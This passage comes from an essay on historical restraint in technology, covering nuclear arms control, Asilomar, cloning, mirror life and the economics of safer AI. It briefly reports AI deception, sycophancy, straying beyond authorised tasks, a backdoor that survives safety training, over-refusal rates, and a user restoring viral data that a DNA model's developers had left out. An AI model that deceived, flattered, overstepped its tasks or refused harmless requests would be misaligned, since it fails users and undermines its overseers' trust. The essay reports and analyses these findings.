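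Maas warns that such cases are easy to overlook. People remember new weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that were never built, so they underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Historians who find an abandoned project may also assume it could never have worked. They are sometimes right, but Maas thinks that in a few cases governments stopped because of genuine concern about risks, treaties, their reputation or public pressure.

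Suppose that governments consider 100 weapons, build 60 and drop 40, and that records survive for only 10 of the 40. Restraint will then appear in 10 of 70 recorded cases, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%. But if 30 of the dropped weapons were useless, governments showed real restraint with only 10 of 70 useful weapons, which is again 14%. Maas's warning is a good reason to distrust low estimates, but a longer list of abandoned weapons will improve them only if somebody also works out which of those weapons were worth having.

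Teller's bomb probably had a substitute in ordinary hydrogen bombs. The area that a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the energy released, so a bomb 10,000 times as powerful as a one-megaton bomb destroys only about 460 times the area. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs would release the same energy and could destroy more than twenty times as much land. A government that already had hydrogen bombs therefore lost very little by not building Teller's. Many of the other rejected weapons had similar substitutes, so their rejection is weak evidence for or against Barnett and colleagues' prediction.

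Countries also revive some abandoned ideas. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, partly because long-range ballistic missiles could serve the same purpose. Russia later took up the idea and announced a long test flight in October 2025.

Maas's wider survey includes an early attempt to build AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved money to more practical computing. If that decision counts as restraint, it only delayed AI.

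Governments found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the project, or if the public disliked it. Maas thinks AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all. The difference in profits seems the most important, because an AI company can sell each model it makes on the way to a more powerful one, while an unfinished bomb is worth nothing. Maas also says AI lacks many of the features that have helped countries agree on joint bans.

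### Arms control in 2026

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen by more than 80%. Treaties set limits and let each superpower check what the other was doing, but most of the reduction came after the Cold War ended and neither side needed so many. At the height of their rivalry, the early limits on missiles did not stop either side from adding warheads.

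Those limits are now gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspections had stopped in 2020. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated, but President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants a new agreement to include China, but no negotiations have begun.

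Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

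The NPT is also under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Much of the dispute was about Iran. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran objected that the conference had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) found that the treaty's members still generally supported it.

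SIPRI expects the total number of warheads to start rising again soon, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. Limits on the size of arsenals seem to last only while the rivals want them. The limit on the number of nuclear powers has been more durable, because no new country has tested a bomb since North Korea in 2006.

### Nuclear weapons and the five questions

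After Hiroshima, nobody doubted the harm nuclear weapons could do, but governments disagreed about whether having them made their own country safer, and for some countries it may have. This makes nuclear weapons harder to limit than a pollutant, which hardly anybody wants for its own sake.

The United States and the Soviet Union had no substitute for nuclear weapons, because no stronger country could protect either from the other. Many smaller countries could rely on an ally for protection, or had no enemy that made a bomb seem necessary.

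North Korea probably made itself safer from invasion by defying the limits on nuclear weapons, but doing so left it poor and isolated. Most countries would have gained less from the bomb. Japan and West Germany became two of the world's richest countries without it, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect any country that does without AI to fall far behind. The nuclear record supports their prediction for the leading rivals, none of which gave up the bomb. It counts against a broader claim that every country able to build a powerful weapon will do so. South Korea and Taiwan fit their argument least well, because both had a strong motive to build the bomb and stopped under pressure.

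Compliance was easiest to check for large objects and declared material. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count declared nuclear fuel, but Iraq showed that a country could hide a great deal from both.

**How long did it take?** The NPT took effect in 1970, almost 25 years after the first bomb, and by then five countries had openly tested one. Most other countries have gone without nuclear weapons for more than half a century. That is about twice as long as the world has held back from human cloning, a generation of restraint that Barnett and colleagues consider too short to prove much.

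## Genetic engineering and human cloning: restraint begun by scientists

Governments led all the efforts described so far. In genetic engineering, scientists stopped first, and they did so before the technology had hurt anyone.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one species and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories grow and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he paused the work.

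Other groups moved quickly, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put working genes for resistance to an antibiotic into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone a few kinds of experiment. Time's *DOOMSDAY* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

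In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on weakened bacteria. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

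The effects of the two kinds of containment multiply. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If an accident let one in a million out of the building, a million would escape. With an EK2 strain, the expected number of survivors would be 0.01, or about one for every hundred such accidents.

Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. The guidelines included a procedure for revising them, and the NIH relaxed them substantially starting in 1979. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

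### Why the pause held

Cernea Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments in 1975. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of breaking a pause, the chance that all of them would comply would be 82% with ten laboratories (0.98¹⁰) and about 1 in 24,000 with 500.

The scientists also depended on the same funders. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, adopted its own rules in 1977, although the National Library of Medicine states that no local law passed.) Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but they generally chose to.

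The short list also helped, because biologists could tell whether an experiment was on it and could do plenty of other research in the meantime. The pause was much easier to accept than a permanent ban, since it lasted only seven months, until a meeting the scientists had promised to hold to decide what came next.

Commercial interests were not yet a large obstacle to restraint. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent in 1974, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech until 1976, so the pause was over before investors had much to lose from it.

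### What Asilomar left out

Critics object that the scientists reached agreement by avoiding the hardest questions. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the meeting considered "the means, not the ends" and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. GMWatch also reports that the biologist David Baltimore, who had helped Berg plan the pause, in 1974 described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses".

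Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, finds three competing accounts of Asilomar. People remember it as a model of responsible science, as a needless disruption, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. The second account relies on hindsight. The hazards did turn out to be small, but nobody knew that in 1974, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for finding out. The third account is more plausible, since the scientists did avoid federal legislation. But they also accepted rules that proved stricter than necessary, which they would hardly have done if they had only wanted to escape regulation.

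The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days. Participants might have agreed on nothing if they had also had to decide whether people should ever genetically engineer their children. But because they left that question out, scientists had no agreed answer to it when the technology made such engineering possible.

### Cloned and edited humans

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Governments responded quickly, although nobody had cloned a person. President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because countries disagreed about whether scientists should be free to clone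 embryos for research. The United States still has no federal ban on reproductive cloning, though several states have banned it.

A religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. Cloning is also dangerous and inefficient. The Scottish team used 277 eggs to get one lamb, and the Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos to get two live births.

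Editing genes in embryos proved harder to prevent. From 2012, a method called CRISPR made gene editing cheap enough for thousands of laboratories. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Congress also stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

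In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. He Jiankui's team also washed the father's sperm to remove the virus, so the edit was not needed to prevent infection at conception. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then changed its criminal law to ban implanting edited or cloned human embryos.

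The punishment did not end interest in the technology. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced almost $30 million for research on embryo editing, with backers including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up testing ways to repair defective genes. Its founder, Cathy Tie, wants to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

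Most families at risk of a genetic disease already have a good substitute for embryo editing. Doctors can create several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. If both parents each carry one copy of a faulty gene and a child needs two copies to become ill, each embryo has a three-quarters chance of being healthy. With five embryos, the chance that none is healthy is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If one parent has a disease that a single copy causes, the chance is usually (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Editing would offer more to the few couples whose embryos are all affected, and to parents who want traits that neither of them can pass on.

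### Do slow payoffs explain the restraint?

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample to their view, but they give it little weight. They argue that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so avoiding it is weak evidence that people can resist a technology that gives an advantage quickly.

No country lost much by abstaining from human cloning. If a government had cloned its best scientists in 1998, the clones would now be 28. Each would have needed a mother, an upbringing and an education, and might not have chosen to become a scientist. AI developers can copy a trained system in far less time.

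But delayed benefits cannot be the whole explanation, because governments often pursue technologies that take decades to deliver benefits. Solar power was one, and governments have funded research on nuclear fusion since the 1950s. Delayed benefits make restraint easier, but people still need a reason to hold back. With cloning, the reasons were the danger to the child and a widespread feeling that copying people is wrong.

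Clinics and scientists could gain quickly by breaking the rules. A fertility clinic could have charged for a cloned baby as soon as it was born, and some people would probably have paid, since pet owners have paid an American company about $50,000 for a cloned dog. He Jiankui could hope for immediate scientific fame. But the medical risk, the law and the fear of disgrace seem to have stopped nearly all clinics and scientists from trying.

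Scientists also found a substitute for cloned embryos in research. In 2006 and 2007 Japanese researchers showed how to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like those of an embryo, which removed one of the main reasons for perfecting human cloning.

Recombinant DNA is a better test of a technology with a quick payoff, and it fits Barnett and colleagues' prediction. Scientists delayed and regulated it, and within eight years of the pause it was producing medicine for sale. However, Berg and his colleagues never tried to give it up, so the case does not show that such an attempt would have failed.

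The reply therefore holds for rivalry between countries, where cloning is weak evidence about AI. The reply explains less about companies and individual researchers. Embryo editing may be another test if it becomes safe and profitable, because clinics could then earn money long before any country gained an advantage.

### Mirror life: a warning before the invention

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed building blocks for DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create a mirror bacterium, argued against ever making one.

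In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise molecules partly by their handedness. In experiments, cells struggle to cut mirror proteins into the pieces that alert the immune system, and the proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because *E. coli* and many other species can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

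This prediction is based on theory and on experiments with individual molecules. David Bikard, a synthetic biologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thinks that a mirror bacterium could probably survive in nature but that the environment might be toxic to it. A few scientists have suggested creating one to study the danger. David Relman of Stanford replies that this would make a hypothetical danger real. Researchers could instead study the same mismatch by putting ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image environment.

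The solution from Asilomar, which relied on EK2 strains too weak to live outside a laboratory, would not work for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror bacteria that need an artificial nutrient to survive, but rejected the idea because the bacteria might evolve to do without it, and because anyone who had the weakened version could fairly easily engineer a robust one. A single escape could be disastrous, so Bostrom's imperfect ban would not be good enough here.

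They therefore recommend that funders not support attempts to build mirror bacteria, and that governments prevent anyone from producing complete mirror genomes or complete sets of mirror proteins. They want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these break down slowly in the body and can make longer-lasting drugs. This combination of restriction and continued research is close to differential technology development.

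Funders and governments have begun to act on the warning:

- Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- In June 2025 experts at a conference in Paris concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms.
- In 2026 an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation issued a joint statement with the same conclusion, and the British government promised to work on the risks, as GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports.
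- In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

The last measure, like the 1976 guidelines, does not stop privately funded work, and doing so would require a new law. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) binds institutions that take federal money, and a researcher who fails to report forbidden work can lose eligibility for life-science funding for up to five years. Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint has to become durable policy before the technology is feasible, because stopping a determined offender afterwards would be very hard.

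The exact limit is also unsettled. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists want to forbid making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. That would be a clear limit, but it would also rule out a convenient way to make mirror proteins for medicine.

So far, scientists have given up very little through this restraint. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror life, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without creating mirror life. The case shows that scientists can agree to forgo a technology some of them wanted to build, but it doesn't yet show that such an agreement will last once they can build it.

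### The anniversary meeting and AI

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there. This time the programme included biological weapons and AI. The participants published 27 separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than a joint statement. Each appeal needed support from only a tenth of those attending.

One entreaty covers AI, but only its use in biology. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the entreaty recommends building safeguards into AI tools, screening orders for synthetic biological molecules, and confidentially logging those orders. It also proposes tiered access to AI models based on their risk, modelled on the safety levels that grew out of the first Asilomar meeting.

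Participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the known viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of publication, a user had added the missing data and posted the new version online. In the 1970s, Berg needed a handful of laboratories to cooperate, but a safeguard on a freely available model can fail if one person removes it.

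### Genetic engineering and the five questions

Scientists acted on suspected dangers in each of these cases. Their suspicions about recombinant DNA were mostly wrong, but the caution did little harm and the rules were easy to relax. Mistaken caution about a more valuable technology would do more harm.

Recombinant DNA had no real substitute, and scientists soon resumed using it. Most of the technologies that people have avoided for longer, or promised to avoid, have substitutes. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that substitutes make restraint easier.

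Breaking the rules could bring fame to individual scientists and customers to clinics, but no country stood to gain a decisive advantage. China imprisoned He Jiankui when it could have treated him as a national asset, and it gave up little by doing so.

Compliance was hard to check. He Jiankui had told several foreign scientists about his plans, but none of them stopped him, and the public learned of the twins only after their birth. Research on mirror life may be easier to monitor while it still requires rare materials. Adamala and colleagues suggest tracking purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA.

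The pause on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, and strict rules lasted a few more years. Restraint on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years. The agreement on mirror life is two years old and, if the forecasts are right, will not be seriously tested until at least the mid-2030s.

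## Whether safer AI could win as clean energy did

Nobody was making money from mirror bacteria, so biologists could promise not to build them. AI companies would lose far more by making a similar promise. Some people therefore hope to follow the example of solar power instead, by making safer AI so good or so cheap that companies choose it for their own reasons.

### Three proposals

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, compares alignment to clean energy in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. AE Studio expects aligned systems to become the better product, because customers want AI that reliably does what they ask. Many people instead expect an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. AE Studio suggests that governments offer computing time, grants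 or preference in public contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods, much as feed-in tariffs rewarded solar power.

Drago sees AI that augments people as the equivalent of renewable energy. Drago expects automation to create a "countermarket" of people who will pay for tools that keep them employable. These might include assistants trained on one person's knowledge and designed to serve that person's interests, cheap models that small businesses run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Augmenting tools would have more customers than automation, so their makers could get feedback and improve them faster.

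Other people want to make testing and oversight cheap. Thorough testing is slow today. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, because people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison and then work out why the AI succeeded or failed. If software did most of this work, developers might routinely test thoroughly. Some who argue for this build such software themselves.

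| Proposal | What would replace what | Who pays at first | What would lower the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI as a better product | Reliable systems replace unreliable ones | AI companies, with public grants and contracts | Research and wider use of the methods |
| Augmenting AI | Tools for workers replace systems that do whole jobs | Workers, investors and public services | Feedback from many users |
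| Cheap testing | Automated tests replace manual tests, or no tests | Charities, governments and cautious developers | Reusable software and AI that analyses the results |

Only AI that augments people would be a substitute in the way that solar power is a substitute for coal. Alignment is a safety technology, like the catalytic converter, and testing tools are more like the rollers on which regulators ran cars to measure their exhaust.

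### Human feedback, a safety method that paid

AE Studio's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make models less harmful, but the leading companies adopted it because it also made the models much more useful.

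Even this method weakened some models at first. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the early results. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, got worse at some standard language tasks, although mixing in some of the original training material greatly reduced the decline. Anthropic found that the method made small models somewhat less capable but improved its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

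This success is a weak guide to whether stronger systems can be made safe. Human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model safer and more useful as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a system has more knowledge than its raters, they may miss the harm in an answer and rate it highly. Several studies in Canale's review found that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to give users the answers they wanted. Another found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that methods like these are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligence.

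A recent decision by OpenAI shows that safety can both help and hurt a company's business. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers would dislike both faults, which supports AE Studio's view that alignment is part of quality. But OpenAI lost sales by waiting, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) it says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Delay is also an alignment tax, and could be the most painful kind for a company racing its rivals.

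### Measurements of the alignment tax

Most published measurements are of test scores, not delays. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. In one version the responses included long reasoning, and in the other they were refusals after a short, fixed thought. They then tested the model's accuracy in mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to dangerous questions.

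| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but it then reasoned worse than before it had learned to reason. That is a very large safety tax, though the training was crude because it included no ordinary problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training.

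Later work suggests that this is too pessimistic. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step of training, they calculated which small change to the model would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning. Suppose the safety change is (3, −1), where the second number is its effect along the direction that improves reasoning. Their method drops the −1 and makes the change (3, 0), which keeps about 95% of its size. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the protection is exact only for infinitely small steps and real steps are larger.

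A model with 14 billion parameters scored 73.4 on general tests before this training and 73.8 after it. Five other methods lowered the same model's score to between 64.4 and 72.6. But when Sun and colleagues tested a smaller model on harmless requests that look suspicious, it wrongly refused 22% of them, up from 5% before safety training. Without extra practice on harmless requests, it refused 48%. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals because most requests don't look suspicious, but each wrongful refusal still makes the model less useful to a customer, however well it can reason.

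In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer from the start of training. They generated millions of documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, and used them as about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. When given a choice between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, the model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. The advantage survived the usual later training, and average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. The loss of ability is better established than the gain in safety, because a model can pick the right answer in a written scenario and still behave badly when it has real work to do.

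Other results from 2026 are also encouraging:

- *Thomson* (2026) reports bringing the values of freely available models into line with a published set of principles, with essentially no loss of ability.
- *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) attributes the disappearance of the tax between two generations of the Chinese Qwen models to better training data.
- *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

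If the alignment tax grows faster than the models do, good results on small models mean little. Canale tests this by writing the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety as

B = aN^α

where N is the size of the model, a is a constant, and α shows how fast the effort grows. When α is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in step with the model. For resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, α was 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times the effort (10^0.6). For truthfulness the effort hardly changed with size. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to tell.

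Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with a few hundred examples, but when they didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training in four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems, but whether trainers know the trigger probably matters for them too. The tax on correcting a known fault looks small and is often avoidable, but its size is unknown for faults that nobody has found.

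### Does safe AI have to be cheaper?

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, but it may not have to be. If safety measures lower a model's performance by 1%, fear of lawsuits and lost customers could be enough to make a company adopt them. Newman also expects the cost of AI safety to be trivial compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system.

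But two groups might still choose unsafe AI. Companies that expect to lose the market if they fall a month behind may refuse even a short delay. And some users want a system because it is unsafe. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no use for a model that refuses, even if it is free. Clean energy didn't face this second problem, because nobody needs electricity to be dirty, so a factory owner loses nothing by buying solar power at the same price.

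Customers also have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people, just as car buyers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust. AE Studio's argument is therefore strongest for failures that customers themselves notice and suffer from. Newman points out that even in energy, people often ignore improvements, such as insulation, that would save them money, so governments have had to add mandates to the incentives.

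### Tools for workers against full automation

The case for public support of AI that augments workers comes mainly from economists. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do. Of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them, and mechanics' training loses its value. Another, which is pro-worker, suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then handle harder faults.

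They believe companies invest too little in tools like the second one. A company whose workers have rare skills has to share its profits with them, so its managers may automate to weaken the workers' bargaining power, even if this makes production less efficient. Software firms have built their businesses around selling automation. Many AI researchers see machines that can outdo people at everything as the highest goal of their field.

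As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy, including research grants, prizes, stricter antitrust enforcement and equal taxes on hiring workers and buying software. They would start with health care and education, where the American government is already a major customer, paying for 43% of health spending and 92% of spending on schools. A 2009 law set a precedent by paying hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalising those that did not. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But officials can check whether a hospital has electronic records much more easily than they could tell whether a tool has made nurses' skills more valuable.

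The economist Joshua Gans thinks "pro-worker AI" is a confused category. *wtf is pro worker ai* points out that skills command high wages partly because they are scarce, so a tool that spreads them helps some workers and hurts others. Schools have the same effect, but education isn't called anti-worker. Gans also says that economists recognised fossil fuels as a problem because nobody was paying for the pollution. He finds no equally clear unpaid cost here.

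Automation that reduces output to weaken workers is a partial answer to Gans, because it makes society poorer. But nobody knows how common it is, and Gans argues in an earlier post, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, that reorganising a business around AI is so difficult that companies do it only when the gains are large. Tools are also hard to classify. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give the example of an app that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks. It seems to use much the same technology as the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers, and they say the difference is the intention.

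This similarity weakens the comparison with solar power. Making more solar panels did not make coal plants cheaper. But both kinds of AI use the same chips and models, so progress in augmenting AI usually helps automation too.

Automation also has an advantage that grows as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and makes one unit of a product in that time. An AI system can make the same unit alone for a dollars, or it can help the worker make k units an hour at the same hourly cost of a. The worker with the tool is as cheap as the machine alone when

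(40 + a) / k = a

so k must be (40 + a) / a. If the AI costs $20, the tool has to make the worker three times as productive. If it costs $2, the worker has to become 21 times as productive. A learning curve can lower the cost of the tool, but it doesn't lower the wage.

This calculation supports Mechanize's prediction that full automation will win on cost, if the machine's work is as good as the worker's. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that in many jobs it isn't. A tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while a system that works alone has to be almost flawless. This is a good argument today for AI that assists workers, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Customers may still prefer a human teacher or nurse, and the law may require a person to make some decisions.

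Workers could also stay competitive by accepting lower pay, but that would defeat the purpose. In an article that Drago quotes, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize estimated a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to survive.

Even if AI that augments workers eventually loses out to AI that replaces them, supporting it for a time could make sense. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, model a government that chooses between technologies. If it could move money from owners to workers at no cost, it should choose the most productive technology and share the proceeds. But redistribution is wasteful and politically difficult, so it can be better to choose a less productive technology that raises workers' pay.

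Suppose one technology produces 100 and pays workers 40, while another produces 95 and pays them 50. The government should choose the second if moving 10 to the workers through taxes would waste more than 5. Now suppose AI has become much more capable, so the first technology produces 1,000 and pays workers 10, while the second produces 600 and pays them 30. Steering toward the second would now give up 400 of output to raise wages by 20, and almost any tax could transfer that much with less waste. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find the same general pattern in the latest version of their paper. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond some point the government should rely more on redistribution.

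On this view, AI that augments workers would give governments time to build a better system of redistribution. Solar subsidies had a different purpose, since they paid for a technology that its supporters expected to keep outcompeting its rivals after the subsidies ended.

### Paying for safety that somebody can test

A subsidy for alignment could go to ordinary research relabeled as alignment. A commenter on AE Studio's post asked whether the government could tell safety work from work on making AI more capable. The difficulty shows in AE Studio's own list of ten alignment techniques that improve performance. One of them has a model generate and recombine its answers to solve harder planning problems, which improves its planning but doesn't obviously make it safer. Companies would do such research without a subsidy.

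Governments avoided this problem with solar power by paying for metered electricity. Rewarding a company for using approved alignment methods would be more like paying people to own solar panels without checking whether the panels work. AI subsidies that reward results would require reliable safety tests, so AE Studio's proposal depends on cheap testing.

Oil and gas operators now often repair large methane leaks within days because infrared cameras on satellites show which sites are leaking. Cheap public tests could likewise show which AI models flatter or deceive users. AI companies already advertise their positions in public chatbot rankings, so they might compete on honesty if buyers could compare it.

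Companies may train their models just to pass the tests, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. Tests can also become cheaper without detecting the right things. Most customers now want tests for offensive language, false statements and compliance with the law. Few are asking for tests of deception over long tasks, which matter more for catastrophic risks, so somebody else may have to create a market for them.

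One way to do so is an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a product if it meets a set standard, made before the product exists or before anyone makes enough of it. The best-known example was for a vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis and were killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Drug companies sold a vaccine in rich countries but had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay much.

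In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for suitable vaccines. Manufacturers that signed up agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received an extra $3.50 for each of their early doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the bonus on its first 64 million doses, and the company had to sell the other 236 million of its ten-year supply without the bonus. The donors would have paid nothing if no suitable vaccine had appeared or no country had wanted it.

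GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer joined the scheme in 2010, and within a decade about 60 poor countries were using the vaccines. It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Both companies had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the scheme began, so the money probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the donors paid too much.

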